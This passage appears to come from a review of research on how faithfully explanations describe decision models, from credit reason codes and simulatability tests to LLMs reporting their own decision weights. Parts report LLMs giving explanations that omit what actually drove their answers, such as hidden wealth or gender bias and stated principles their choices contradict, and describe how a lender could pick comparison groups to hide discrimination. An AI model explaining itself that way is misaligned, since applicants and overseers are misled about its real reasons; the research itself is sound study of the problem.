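A lender that uses the passing mark as the benchmark must still choose which passing applicants to compare against. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* measured how much this choice matters in simulated credit records with six groups of features. The model declined the riskiest 20% of applicants. For 400 declined applicants in each of five simulated datasets, the researchers computed the reasons twice, each time against 50 people who had narrowly passed. One set was a random sample, and the other contained the 50 that the model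 treated as most similar to the applicant.

The choice of comparison group affected the leading reason much more than the model's errors did. Switching from the random sample to the similar applicants changed the leading reason for 32% of the declined applicants, while replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for about 7%.

In the most detailed example, an applicant had one account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of their revolving credit limit. Compared with the random sample, late payments contributed 1.87 to the log-odds and revolving credit contributed almost nothing (−0.07), because that sample also used 53% on average. The similar applicants had all been late with a payment too, but they used 27% of their limits. Compared with them, late payments contributed 0.61 and revolving credit 1.14. The researchers picked this case because the change between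 the two comparisons was unusually large.

The model was a set of boosted decision trees, so the 32% doesn't carry over directly to logistic regression. But changing the comparison group also changes the contributions in logistic regression, each by the feature's weight times the difference between the two groups' averages for that feature. If the lender compared the loan applicant only with people who had also missed one payment, the missed payment would contribute nothing.

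The same arithmetic could hide discrimination completely. In the model with a weight on sex, comparing women only with women who passed makes the contribution of sex 0.25 × (1 − 1) = 0. Sex would then not appear in the list of reasons, however long the list was, and the lender could defend the method by saying that it compares similar applicants.

### When criteria for faithfulness disagree

Shanklin and colleagues argued in November 2026 that when different comparisons produce different reasons, there is no general answer to which reason is faithful. In their view, everyone agrees that a faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but an explanation such as a list of features leaves unclear what is being claimed. Listing "income" could mean that the refusal depended on income, or that income alone was enough to produce it.

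An explanation can be sufficient without being comprehensive. Suppose a model adds a single penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. An explanation that names only one factor passes a test of sufficiency, because that factor alone would have triggered the penalty, but fails a test of comprehensiveness, because removing it would have changed nothing while the other factor was still bad.

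Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in a common form:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\,\ell(\omega; s)\,]$$

Here e is the explanation, x is the case and s is the model's score. Each ω is a comparison between the case and an altered version of it, drawn from a chosen set ν. ℓ is the rule for grading how well the model's response fits the explanation, and 𝒜 is the method for combining the grades, usually averaging. The criteria differ in their choices of ν, ℓ and 𝒜.

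A linear model removes some of the disagreement between criteria. If every removed feature takes its average value, sufficiency and comprehensiveness both favour the list with the largest total contribution, so they rank lists of the same length in the same order. Other criteria still conflict with them. Infidelity tests whether the numbers in an explanation predict how the output changes when the inputs change. The loan model's raw weights predict this perfectly, but not its centred contributions, which would predict that another 1,000 dollars of income raises the log-odds by 0.40, when it lowers them by 0.02.

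Another criterion, faithfulness correlation, replaces groups of features with reference values and measures how closely the change in the model's score tracks the sum of the numbers the table gives for those features. With the average applicant as the reference, the centred contributions get a correlation of 1 and the weights get 0.86. Each criterion therefore gives a higher score to a different table, though both tables correctly describe the same logistic regression.

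Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose, its form and the rules that govern it. They test this on a method from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which uses Shapley values to divide the log-odds gap between a refused applicant and an approved reference profile. The method's published example uses a favourable reference profile, set at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the passing mark instead, because a notice explains why the lender refused an applicant and should show where the application fell short. By that reasoning, income is the main reason for refusing the loan applicant.

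This part of the argument is convincing and agrees with one of the two methods in the commentary. It works less well when a notice's purposes conflict, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge for features that interact. In their example, a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure was a mistake, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

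They don't offer a rule for such cases, and ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't settle them. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. The ranking would therefore attribute none of the penalty to either factor.

An ordinary logistic regression avoids this dispute because its features don't interact in log-odds, but conflicting purposes still cause trouble. Besides deterring discrimination, notices are meant to help applicants improve their applications and correct errors. To do either, the woman in the first example needs to hear about her missed payment, income and debt ratio. Her sex is useless as advice, but it is the most important thing the notice could contain for deterring discrimination. The most serious objection to the argument is that if the purpose decides which criterion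 applies, a lender could choose whichever purpose makes its preferred notice count as faithful, which would allow fairwashing again.

As a partial answer, Shanklin and colleagues say lenders should state their choices and justify them against the regulation as well as the purpose. The ban on excluding a principal reason then limits what a lender can leave out to make its advice more helpful. For a logistic regression, a more practical solution is to stop using one short letter for both purposes. The applicant can get the few reasons that matter most to her, and an auditor can get all the weights, where +0.25 for being a woman is easy to see. To find proxies, the auditor would also need data on who the applicants are.

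## Whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model

An accurate letter explaining a decision can still leave the applicant unable to tell what would have changed it. Claim-by-claim scoring doesn't detect this, because it checks only what the text contains. Researchers therefore also test how well a reader who has seen the explanation can predict the model's output for new or altered cases. This is called the explanation's simulatability.

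Accuracy alone would give the explanation too much credit, since a reader with some common sense gets many cases right anyway. The score has to be the improvement over a reader who has no explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide that improvement by the largest one possible and call the result normalised simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

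A gain of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative value means it misled the reader.

### Running the test on the loan model

The loan applicant has a risk of 11.9%, and the lender's limit is 10%. A tester can change one feature at a time, hold the others fixed and ask whether the lender would now approve the loan. The formula gives the exact answer for each change.

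Suppose one reader has no letter and expects any change that sounds like an improvement to win approval. Another reader has a letter that correctly says the missed payment and the debt ratio raised the estimate, while the income and the missing checking account lowered it.

| Change | New risk | Lender's decision | Prediction without a letter | Prediction with the correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
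| Opens a checking account | 16.8% | refused | approved | refused |
| No missed payment | 5.7% | approved | approved | approved |
| Income of 70,000 dollars | 8.3% | approved | approved | approved |
| Debt ratio of 15% | 10.4% | refused | approved | approved |

The letter raises the reader's accuracy from 50% to 75%, so its gain is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. The reader still gets one of the four predictions wrong because the letter gives the directions of the weights but not their sizes. A reader who also had the weights could get all four right, for a gain of 1, but would have to do the arithmetic.

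The letter that wrongly gives the missing account as a reason for refusal scores 0 because its reader would predict approval in all four cases, just like the reader without a letter. The false claim only confirms what most people would assume. A letter with the false claim that a high income counts against applicants would score −0.5, since its reader would also get the income case wrong. A surprising error therefore lowers the score more than a plausible one, although LLMs mostly make plausible errors. Both errors count equally in claim-by-claim scoring, which is a good reason to use that method as well.

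Simulatability is better at catching omissions. For example, the explanation "Your income did most to lower our estimate" is accurate, but it would not improve any of the reader's four predictions.

The score also depends on which cases the tester picks. If the test covered only the missed payment and the income, common sense alone would predict every case correctly, and the formula would divide zero by zero. Mayne and colleagues warn that the measure becomes unstable as accuracy without an explanation approaches 100%.

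### Self-explanations as a guide to an LLM's answers

Mayne and colleagues applied their measure to LLMs that explained their own answers, so they had no known weights or table of feature attributions to check the explanations against. Their seven datasets covered subjects such as heart disease, employee turnover, income and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. An LLM read a short description of a case, gave a yes-or-no answer and explained it. Five LLMs then predicted its answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it.

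The similar cases were mostly real entries from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. Using real entries avoids the medically impossible patients that artificial changes to features can produce. The study covered 18 LLMs and 7,000 pairs of cases.

The explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions for all 18 LLMs, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. For the best LLMs, predictors made about a third fewer mistakes with the explanations than without them. The average normalised gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas.

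Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues list how often this happened for ten LLMs, from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, although a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

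Part of the shortfall comes from randomness, because an LLM can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor could reach a gain of at most 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations achieved 35.6%. A logistic regression has no such limit because it always gives the same output for the same input.

It is less clear how much of the gain reflects the LLM's actual decision process. In another test, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an LLM that had given the same answer but belonged to a different model family. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that LLMs have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which seems reasonable because the difference was consistent across all five model families. But roughly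 nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a different LLM with access only to the question and the answer.

Hong and Roth found something similar with questions about a passage of text. Reasoning that an LLM wrote before answering raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points for explanations it wrote afterwards. However, Llama's reasoning also raised the accuracy of predictions about other LLMs' answers, by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for its own. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not the Office of Eastern Medicine in the question. This helps a reader predict any competent model's answer because it helps the reader answer the question.

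### Readers that bypass the explanation

A reader who can solve the task may not need the explanation to predict the model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) showed how much this can distort tests with LLM readers. The LLMs had to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as ones that sorted biographies by occupation or film reviews by sentiment. The explanations included lists of influential words, written reasons and descriptions of concepts inside the classifier.

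The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a reader who always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, LLMs given only the task description and category names scored above 70%, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

Adding explanations changed few of the LLMs' predictions. Three of the four LLMs improved slightly, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. The content of the explanation could also make little difference. One method described the classifier's dentist class with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. Both explanations led to the same average score of 71.2% on a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explicitly telling the LLMs to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

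One remedy is to hide the category names, so that the reader has to predict "Class_0" instead of "surgeon", but an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that did only this, in effect "Class_0 is surgeon". It scored higher than every other concept-based explanation they tested, even though it contained no information about how the classifier makes decisions.

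They recommend several safeguards:

- Include many cases that the model gets wrong, since a reader who just solves the task will miss most of them.
- Compare every explanation with one that only reveals the hidden labels.
- Use several LLMs as readers, preferably strong ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test often enough to get stable results, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
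- Choose unfamiliar or difficult tasks that general knowledge can't solve.

The criticism applies only partly to Mayne and colleagues' results. They subtracted the accuracy without an explanation, so their predictors got no credit for cases they could already solve. They also showed the predictors the original answer in both conditions, so the explanations had no hidden label to reveal. If a predictor ignored good explanations, the measured gain would be too small. But subtraction can't separate information about the model from help with the task, as the swapped explanations show.

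Poché and colleagues used LLMs with at most 15 billion parameters and without step-by-step reasoning, and they caution that stronger LLMs might behave differently. A stronger LLM might attend more to the explanation, but it would also be better at solving the task without it.

### Why arbitrary weights would help

A tester can make a logistic regression unfamiliar by drawing its weights at random. In the loan model, income might then raise the risk of default, while missed payments lower it. A reader relying on general knowledge about credit would predict the direction of a change correctly only half the time, so any consistent improvement would have to come from the explanation. Knowing that the possible labels are "approved" and "refused" would not help, because the reader still has to work out which one applies.

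The same change would expose an LLM that writes explanations from general knowledge, as the one in Kim and colleagues' test did.

Replacing the feature names with letters would remove the reader's expectations. Keeping the real names would instead test whether the reader accepts an explanation that contradicts common sense. If the same accurate explanation led to good predictions about "Feature D" but poor ones about checking accounts, the reader probably didn't believe it.

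Even with arbitrary weights, the tester has to balance the outcomes, because if the model approves 90% of the altered cases, a reader who always says "approved" will be right 90% of the time. The reader may also understand the weights but get the sum wrong, as Cahlik and colleagues' small LLMs did when they had to answer immediately. Giving the reader a calculator, or asking only about the direction of a change, would separate arithmetic errors from misunderstandings of the weights. A high score on an artificial model doesn't show that a letter about a realistic model helps applicants.

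### People predicting linear models

Researchers have tested people on linear models for years, usually by showing them the weights rather than written explanations. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) came close to testing this with arbitrary weights. The researchers trained logistic regressions on made-up data with two to five features, labelled a, b, c and so on. A worksheet led participants through each multiplication, the sum and the logistic function. Participants then predicted the model's output after a small change to one input.

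Of the 930 people who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had tried their best, 64% got the original output right, 62% got the altered one right, and only 46% got both right. Guessing would be right half the time on each question, so the normalised gain on the original case was only about 27%. People had a complete and exact description of the model, but had difficulty using it. People did better with decision trees, where 77% answered each question correctly.

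Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, using a linear regression that predicted New York apartment prices. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used two or eight features, but its predictions were practically the same either way.

People guessed the model's predictions most accurately when they saw the weights of a two-feature model, and least accurately when they saw the weights of an eight-feature model. Those who saw the two weights didn't follow their model more closely than those who saw an eight-feature model as a black box, although following it would have made their own price estimates more accurate.

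Seeing the weights also made some mistakes harder to catch. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than those who could not. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, which suggests the weights had distracted people from the apartment. A loan officer with a full table of contributions might overlook an odd application for the same reason.

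In another early experiment, people seemed to benefit from weights mainly while they could see them. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a logistic regression that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake based on single words. During training, some participants saw the words highlighted by weight. They could also edit a review and watch the model's confidence change. The test had no highlights.

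| | Without highlights | With highlights during training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses of the model's output | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Reviews whose classification people reversed by editing, training | 8.2% | 36.7% |
| Reviews whose classification people reversed by editing, test | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Average reduction in the model's confidence, test | 5.9 points | 8.9 points |

The highlights hardly helped people guess the model's output, but they did help people edit reviews to lower the model's confidence, and some of that benefit lasted into the test. Arora and colleagues argue that people can learn a few associations between words and outputs without understanding how they combine. Those associations would be enough for many loan applicants, who need to know which changes would help but don't need to calculate their exact risk.

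None of these experiments gave people an LLM's explanation of a linear model. The closest human evidence comes from XAIstories, which turns SHAP tables into stories. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that in the original study by David Martens and colleagues (2025), general users found the stories more convincing than the SHAP values alone in 93% of cases, and their scores on an objective test of understanding tended to improve greatly. The stories did not affect whether people's decisions agreed with the AI's.

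That study measured understanding as well as persuasion. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) instead asked participants how well they felt they understood an AI system and how much they trusted its decisions, with and without an LLM's text beside a chart. Their answers can't replace a prediction test, because people can feel that they understand a model without being able to predict what it will do.

 

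### Confidence without accuracy

*Quality Without Usefulness* compared confidence with accuracy directly, but used LLM judges in place of human readers. The judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, also wrote the explanations, which were of a model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. The explanations described SHAP values from boosted decision trees, not raw weights.

In one experiment, the judges estimated each forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 41.7% of the time with tables of SHAP values and the model's performance figures, and 39.2% of the time when they also had the written explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.33 with only the basic inputs, 3.81 with the tables and 3.92 with the text as well. Most of the increase came from the tables, and the increase from the text was not statistically significant.

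A second experiment added a placebo, an explanation written about a different week:

| | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Correct explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The correct explanation significantly raised the judges' confidence but not their accuracy. The placebo raised confidence almost as much, though its effect narrowly missed significance. This supports the researchers' view that the mere presence of text makes the judges more confident, but the effect is small. The condition without text was nominally the same in both experiments, but the judges' accuracy was 41.7% in one and 45.0% in the other, so differences of a few points mean little.

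In the experiment most like the loan test, judges predicted whether a forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same when influential inputs were changed. Their accuracy was 53.3% with the SHAP values alone and 57.9% with the explanation added. That is a normalised gain of about 10%, close to the bottom of Mayne and colleagues' range, but with only 60 forecasts it was not significant. The explanation also had little to add because the judges already had the numbers it described, which an applicant who receives only a letter would not have.

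Explanations did the clearest harm when the data was corrupted. The researchers altered figures for past electricity use so that they no longer fitted the season, then asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges recognised 30% of the unreliable forecasts without an explanation, but only 15% with one. The explanations described the SHAP values of the corrupted data as if nothing were wrong. A loan letter could mislead in the same way by accurately describing how the model used a mistyped income.

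### When people accept wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people on an LLM's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems rather than on a linear model. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

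| What people saw besides the problem | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer and a summary of the LLM's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and the LLM's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

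One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers. Arguments on both sides were the only explanation that clearly led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of four or even seven percentage points could easily be chance.

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that full reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%. It was 43.9% for one-sided arguments, 41.9% for full reasoning and 40.9% for arguments on both sides. The evidence that one-sided arguments mislead people is the small rise in wrong answers accepted.

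People's ratings did not reliably indicate where an explanation came from. They rated one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the LLM had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, but rated the LLM's full reasoning helpful in 56.5%. A different LLM had written the arguments after seeing the answer, so they could not have been a record of how the first LLM reached it.

A loan letter that names the factors for and against approval resembles the two-sided arguments. It might help an applicant notice a mistake, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed, but only if it states the values the lender used. No one has tested whether it would also make applicants better at recognising a wrong refusal.

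## Language models reporting the weights behind their own decisions

A lender could have an LLM decide on applications instead of a logistic regression. The refusal letter would then be a self-explanation, and nobody could check it against a table of weights, because the LLM has no explicit weight for income or missed payments. Researchers have to create a reference, either by training the LLM to follow weights they have chosen or by changing its input and estimating from its answers what it relies on. The LLM isn't given a table of weights or SHAP values in either case.

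### Planting random weights

Plunkett and colleagues planted the weights in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 characters who each make one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between flats or Thor choosing between refrigerators. For each character, the two options always differ on the same five attributes, and each attribute has a random weight between −100 and 100. The character prefers the option with the higher weighted sum of attributes, each rescaled to its range.

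Suppose Macbeth's weights include −60 for floor area and +80 for ceiling height, and two flats differ only on those. One flat is 0.9 of the way up the range for area and 0.2 of the way up for height, so it scores −60 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.2 = −38. The other is at 0.4 and 0.7 and scores +32, so Macbeth chooses the smaller flat with the higher ceiling. Random weights favour small flats as often as large ones, so an LLM can't guess the weights from what people usually want.

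The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) each LLM on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in total. The examples showed the options and the character's choice, but never the weights.
2. Each LLM made 50 new choices per character, every one in a separate conversation.
3. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each character's new choices to estimate the weights the LLM was using.
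4. In other separate conversations, they asked the LLM how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, and told it not to state a choice. They averaged ten reports per character.
5. They compared the reported weights with the estimated ones.

The regression in the third step has the same form as the loan model, except that its inputs are differences between two options, A and B:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\frac{a_i-b_i}{\text{max}_i-\text{min}_i}$$

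Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the options' values for attribute i. The LLM reported its weights in a new conversation, so it could not work them out by looking back at its choices.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights estimated from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Estimated weights and reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Estimated weights and reports by the LLM before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
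| Estimated weights and reports, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The LLMs without fine-tuning were the control. Their reports were almost unrelated to the weights, so common sense can't explain the accuracy of the fine-tuned LLMs' reports.

A correlation of 0.54 is still far from accurate reporting. If both sets of weights followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 68% of the reported directions would be right, compared with 50% by guessing. A correlation of 0.74 would correspond to about 77%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got nearly all directions right when it only had to describe SHAP values in its prompt. The comparison is rough, partly because weights estimated from 50 choices contain errors that would lower the correlation even if a model reported its weights perfectly. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in the literature for people is about 0.80.

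For the last row of the table, the researchers trained the LLMs on the correct weights of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the LLMs had never learned, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

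Plunkett and colleagues take this as a sign that the training improves self-description in general, but it could also have taught the LLMs how to use the scale. "How heavily" sounds like a question about importance, yet a correct answer needs a minus sign whenever the character prefers less of something. An LLM that learned this convention would score better without knowing any more about itself. For the new characters, the random weights also no longer rule out reports based on common sense, since the same idea of Jean Valjean could guide both the choice and the report.

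### Whether accurate reports come from introspection

The researchers leave open whether the LLMs were introspecting. Fine-tuning on choices might, as a side effect, have taught them to describe the preferences without the description depending on whatever produces the choices. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They call a report grounded if the process it describes causes it, and count a report as introspection only if it is both accurate and grounded.

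Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models whose internal computations researchers can inspect. They trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to the unchanged original model. Models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose according to the planted weights, with correlations of about 0.9. Only the largest began to report those weights accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their own choices, and the researchers have no firm explanation for this.

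Even in the largest model, choices became good long before reports became accurate. Early in one training run, the correlation between planted and estimated weights was 0.82, but the correlation between estimated and reported weights was only 0.25. Later in the run, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included reports. An LLM can therefore follow a set of weights quite consistently without being able to state them. The delay may be specific to this setup. In Google's Gemma 4, choices and reports improved together or the reports stayed poor, and the Qwen model reported fairly accurately throughout the run if it could reason before answering.

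To look for a shared cause of choosing and reporting, the researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, one on top of the early version of the model and the other on top of the late version. Both chose well, but only the adapters on the late version reported accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured how similar the two patterns were, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the adapters that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others.

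An intervention supported this result. The researchers switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task, then ran the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect.

Where the preferences are stored in the network also seems to matter. The 14-billion-parameter model's reports were poor when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only the later layers didn't help. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that when a preference is stored late in the network, it comes too late for the parts that put things into words to use it.

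This evidence fits the idea that accurate reporters draw on the same stored preferences when they choose and when they report, but other explanations are possible. The two groups of models overlap in their similarity scores, so the scores can distinguish the groups but not individual models. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator", which gets the right answer by a process unrelated to its choices. Within a single model, similarity also correlated only weakly with accuracy across 100 characters (a correlation of 0.20).

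Another possibility is that the LLM learned about Macbeth rather than about itself. Its training examples describe what Macbeth would choose, and LLMs can sometimes state a rule that they have seen only through examples. Atkinson and colleagues treat their result as one instance of this ability. Shared storage is consistent with this explanation, because the LLM could use one stored fact about Macbeth for both tasks.

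A stricter objection, which they attribute to earlier work by Siyuan Song and colleagues, is that introspection requires privileged access to oneself, not just a causal link. The planted weights are a poor test of that, since anyone with enough of the LLM's choices can estimate them with a logistic regression, without asking it. A lender would care less about whether these reports count as introspection than about whether they are accurate. Their accuracy ranged from worse than useless to good, even among models that all made the right choices.

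### Estimating weights that nobody planted

An off-the-shelf LLM used by a lender has no planted weights, but researchers can still estimate weights by fitting a logistic regression to its choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had LLMs choose between two drugs, policies or software products. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and each was better than the other on at least one. Along with its choice, the LLM named the attribute that had mattered most.

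In the regression, each attribute's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two options' ratings. The other option serves as the baseline, so there is no need to choose between zero and an average. Across four LLM families, each with and without extended reasoning, the regressions predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The LLM named the attribute with the largest contribution in 61.0% of cases.

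That figure probably understates the LLMs' accuracy. Freedman and Toni compared each answer with the main reason for the option that the regression predicted, but in about a fifth of cases the LLM had chosen the other option. An LLM that always gave a reason for its own choice could not match in those cases, and its match rate in the remaining cases would be about 76%.

Some of the other mismatches occurred when the two largest contributions were nearly equal. The researchers compared the LLM's answer with the main reason for the option it had actually chosen. The mismatch rate was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest and 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

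A mismatch could also mean that the regression was wrong. To test this, the researchers took 314 mismatches and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute with the largest contribution in the regression changed the LLM's choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the one the LLM had named changed it in 36.0%. The regression was therefore the better guide to what affected the choice, although the named attributes often mattered too.

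### Changing one concept at a time

Matton and colleagues did not assume that the LLM adds up weighted attributes. They estimated the effect of each concept in a question, such as the candidates' genders, by changing it and leaving everything else alone. Another LLM, GPT-4o, listed the concepts and rewrote the questions. The LLM under test then answered each version 50 times. The effect of a concept C is the average difference between its answers to the original question x and to the K versions in which only C has changed:

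$$\text{effect}(C) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\text{answer}\mid x_k)\,\|\,P(\text{answer}\mid x)\big)$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as they differ. In the opening nursing example, swapping the genders changed GPT-3.5's answers by a divergence of 0.42, but its explanations never implied that gender mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between the size of each concept's effect and how often the explanations imply that it mattered. Because 50 answers give a noisy estimate, the researchers use a statistical model to pool information from similar concepts in other questions.

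In one of their questions, a rich man and a low-income man volunteer at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the LLM has to say which of them is generally incompetent. All three LLMs nearly always answered that this was undetermined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect / mentioned | GPT-4o: effect / mentioned | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect / mentioned |
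|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 / 100% | 0.03 / 100% | 0.03 / 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 / 2% | 0.03 / 0% | 0.03 / 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 2% | 0.64 / 0% | 0.03 / 10% |

GPT-4o attributed its answers to the ambiguity of the men's actions. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who asked for help, though his actions were as ambiguous as before. Matton and colleagues conclude that the explanations hid a safety measure, since developers train LLMs to avoid judging people by their social group.

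The explanations also concealed bias. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth so that the man asking for help was rich, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to call him incompetent, but it never gave wealth as a reason.

On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that this order may not be real. GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid safety measures, so GPT-3.5 may have had the more harmful fault despite its higher score.

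Scores were lower on 30 medical exam questions, from 0.30 for Claude to 0.50 for GPT-3.5. One question describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses to eat. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

These are omissions, like that of the lender who gave three true reasons but left out a fourth. The method is less suited to finding sign errors, because the divergence is positive whichever way the answers move. An explanation that named gender but got the direction of its effect wrong would count as faithful.

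### Feature rankings on tables

*Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (Li, Xu and Li, 2025) tests a situation closer to the lender's. Nine LLMs predicted outcomes such as loan default, diabetes and reoffending from rows of data in 15 datasets, and each ranked the features by importance. The researchers then removed one feature at a time, ranked the features by how much the LLM's accuracy fell, and compared this ranking with the LLM's own.

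On a dataset about income, the correlations for seven LLMs ranged from −0.54 for Mistral 7B to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none was statistically significant. The stated rankings often agreed better with a third one, which ordered the features by how closely they were associated with the outcome in the data. A selection of results shows this pattern and some exceptions:

| Dataset and LLM | Stated ranking and effect of removal | Stated ranking and association in the data |
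|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, GPT-4.1 mini | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| Diabetes, Qwen3 8B | −0.43 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Diabetes, DeepSeek-Llama 8B | 0.95 | −0.29 |
| Reoffending, Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.10 |

Li and colleagues conclude that LLMs tend to explain like statisticians but don't decide the way they claim to. This conclusion is weakened by their prompt, in which they asked for each feature's importance "for predicting the target variable". An LLM could reasonably take that as a question about diabetes and answer it correctly, regardless of which features it had used in its own decisions.

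Removing a feature is also a crude way to measure how much a model relies on it. If the removal corrects as many predictions as it spoils, accuracy stays the same and the feature appears not to matter. For Mistral 7B on the income data, the drops in accuracy had a standard deviation of about one percentage point across features, so their order may be largely due to chance. The study is stronger evidence that LLMs answer such questions from general knowledge than that they misreport their own decisions.

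### Asking what would have changed the answer

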